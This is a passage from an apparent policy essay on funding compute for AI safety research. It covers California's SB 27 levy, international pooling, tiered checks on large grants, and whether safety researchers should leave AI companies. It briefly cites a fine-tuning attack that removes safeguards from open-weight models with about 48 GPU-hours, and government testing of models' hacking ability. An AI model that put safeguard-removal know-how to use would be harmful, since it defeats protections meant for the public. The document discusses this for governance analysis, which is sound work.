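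State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California's legislature on 7 December 2026. The bill would require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety and security, according to Mowshowitz's reading of it in *RTFB* (2026). It would also cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and development. The cap would apply from April 2027 to developers that spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Lifland and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

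If a law only sets a spending minimum, the company still chooses the projects. Lawmakers would have to send part of the money or compute to an outside body to give researchers a better chance of support. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. The auditors could check that a company delivered the computing time it owed, on chips as good as its own.

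Whether companies would relabel their work to avoid a levy depends on what the law counts. If a company could deduct its own safety research, it would have a reason to label more of its research as safety research. A levy on research alone would tempt companies to record research as customer service. A levy on every chip, whatever its use, would give them no reason to relabel. Companies might then move chips abroad or rent them through other firms, but a tax collected when chips are sold would be harder to avoid because, as Belfield notes, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three manufacturers.

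Lifland and colleagues describe a waiting period in SB 27 that would begin after the last change to a frontier model's weights. During that time, a company couldn't use the model to automate research on more capable AI, but could train it further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. A manager who wanted to use the newest model for research immediately would have a strong reason to describe the project as safety work.

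Researchers outside companies might do the same to win free computing time, so the independent body would need staff who can tell the difference. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Gan also cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who found that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A levy could pay for checks on a careless company without making the company more careful.

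A state levy might not last, because the Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 partly because he no longer thinks waiting for Congress is credible. A federal levy would be more secure and would cover companies in every state, but Congress has not yet passed a dedicated law even for NAIRR.

### Several countries pool resources

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes the most ambitious form of pooling. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would help countries share research and access to AI and monitor whether they followed safety rules. Only countries with approved regulation could import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies could also train frontier models together in heavily guarded facilities.

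He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state. Its members would also share the cost. In 2024 he expected a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The researcher could apply to the project for time on its machines, which would already hold the model weights. The members would have to agree on who may retrain a shared model, and the country hosting the machines could overrule them.

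A project like this could easily intensify the race it is meant to calm. China would see its rivals combining their money and chips, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of the project's five phases. Bengio cites a precedent in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

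Belfield's plan also relies on American leadership. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the shutdown of Fable 5 that an AI-producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies. A country that had given up its own programme to join an American one would be badly exposed to such a withdrawal.

Countries could pool only their testing, which would be much cheaper and would give rivals less to fear. Belfield lists ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If the eleven split the cost of the 10 million H100-hours in the earlier estimate, each would pay about $3 million a year. AISI and CAISI have already shown that joint testing works. They tested models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about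 20. Members might still hold back their most important findings, because every country's spies could use a new way to break into computers.

### The five compared

The judgements in the table assume that each institution works roughly as its supporters intend.

| | Companies | Government evaluator | Peer review | Levy and independent body | Pooled countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and donors | Companies, by law | Member states |
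| Who can refuse the retraining experiment | The company | The evaluator or the developer | The panel or the developer | The independent body or a court | The members, above all the host |
| Independence from the tested company | None | Good for chips, weak for models | Good for chips, weak for models | Good | Good, unless companies are partners |
| Independence from politics | Good until a government steps in | Weak | Fairly good | Fairly good once the law has passed | Weak |
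| Access to the newest models | Best | Good while developers cooperate | Poor | Good if the law covers models too | Depends on the host |
| Security | Usually good | Can be the best | Weakest | Depends on where the work runs | Good, but more people have access |
| Speed | Days | Days to weeks | Months | Years to set up, then weeks | Years to set up |
| Scale | Largest | Small | Small to medium | Large | Possibly very large |
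| Fairness to outsiders | Poor | Poor unless it shares its chips | Best | Good | Good for smaller countries |

For the retraining experiment, access to the model matters more than scale, because all five could afford $220,000 of compute. The researcher's best chance today is to work with a government evaluator that the developer trusts. The levy would suit her better in the long run if the law covered models and a government evaluator supplied the secure facility for the most dangerous work. If she only wanted to know whether her method works on an open-weight model, peer review would be enough and much fairer.

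Having several institutions allocate compute also protects a researcher from a refusal by any one of them. A government evaluator might dislike her topic and a review panel might misunderstand it, but it is less likely that both would turn her down. The drawbacks are some duplicated work and more places from which a dangerous model could leak.

### Stricter checks on larger allocations

An experiment that tests for a dangerous capability can also create it. If a researcher suspects that a model can be made better at hacking and she is right, she will finish with a better hacking tool than she started with. A funder who gives her compute therefore has to ask what she will do with the resulting model.

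Whittlestone and colleagues proposed stricter checks for larger grants of compute. People using small amounts of AIRR compute would face few extra questions. Those requesting large amounts would have to show they would use it responsibly, or submit their systems to outside review. The group also wanted cloud providers to check who their largest customers are, as banks do, and the biggest training runs to be reported to the government. These rules would affect very few people.

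Parts of the plan have since appeared in practice. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that American developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump later revoked the Biden order that required this. In Britain, UKRI reviews large requests for AIRR more thoroughly than small ones, but its criteria stress scientific priorities rather than danger.

The size of a grant is also a poorer guide to danger than it seemed in 2023. AIRR's largest open awards are for 1.4 million GPU-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, that would be about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and too little to train a new frontier model from scratch. But removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take very little compute. The fine-tuning attack described earlier needed 48 GPU-hours, so the smallest kind of AIRR award would be enough to run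 it 200 times.

Funders could ask about the model and the training data as well as the number of hours. They would then look closely at a project that retrains a capable model on dangerous examples, even if it needed only one server for an afternoon, but not at a huge physics simulation. This would mainly burden safety researchers, because their proposals look the most alarming. UKRI could reduce the burden by asking AISI, whose staff do similar work, to review such projects within a few days. Kembery and colleagues see a drawback to too much caution, since now may be the best time to experiment on models if today's are less dangerous than tomorrow's.

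### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Whoever controls the chips also needs people who know how to use them, and many of those people work for AI companies. In October 2026, Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave these companies. He wrote that safety work inside them isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release. He also rejected each company's claim that it has to win the race because only it would use AI morally.

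Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says that it and similar groups lack time and people. He doesn't list compute among the shortages. He does have money to offer, since Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work and it plans to secure billions more.

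If LawZero spent all of the $200 million on chips at the September price, it would get about 61 million H100-hours, which OpenAI used every day and a half at the end of 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute doesn't go to safety, however, so a comparison per person is more useful. The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI would cost $624,000 a year at list prices. If 100 people joined LawZero and used as much, the money would last just over three years, not counting salaries. Some researchers would therefore lose less compute by leaving than they might expect, though they would also lose access to the weights of unreleased models, which LawZero can't buy.

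Alexander is the best-known critic of such calls. He calls them SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and worries that they hurt Plan C, which depends on companies having people who take the danger seriously. None of the core claims in Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander's essay is about the compute that people would give up by leaving. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

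Staying at an AI company doesn't guarantee safety researchers compute. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that his safety team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", in messages collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. Employees can lose internal disputes over compute as easily as outsiders can lose grants, and they may have less freedom to complain.

How much a researcher gives up by leaving an AI company also depends on the work. Benton (2026) explains his move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* without mentioning compute. He is concerned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. METR's assessments rely mainly on interviews and internal data, so Benton may hardly miss Anthropic's compute, but someone who studies how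 large models change during training would miss it a great deal.

Safety researchers could keep their compute without compromising their principles if their employer agreed to pause capability research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company could move its capability researchers to safety and product work, then resume capability research if no other company paused. Safety researchers would keep their access to the model weights, gain colleagues, and could use some of the chips freed from capability research. Irving admits that such a conditional promise is harder for companies to make than Alexander assumes, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

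Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Public funders and government evaluators need those people to review proposals and design tests. More public compute could persuade some to stay, particularly those who would otherwise leave because they can't do their research on a university's machines.
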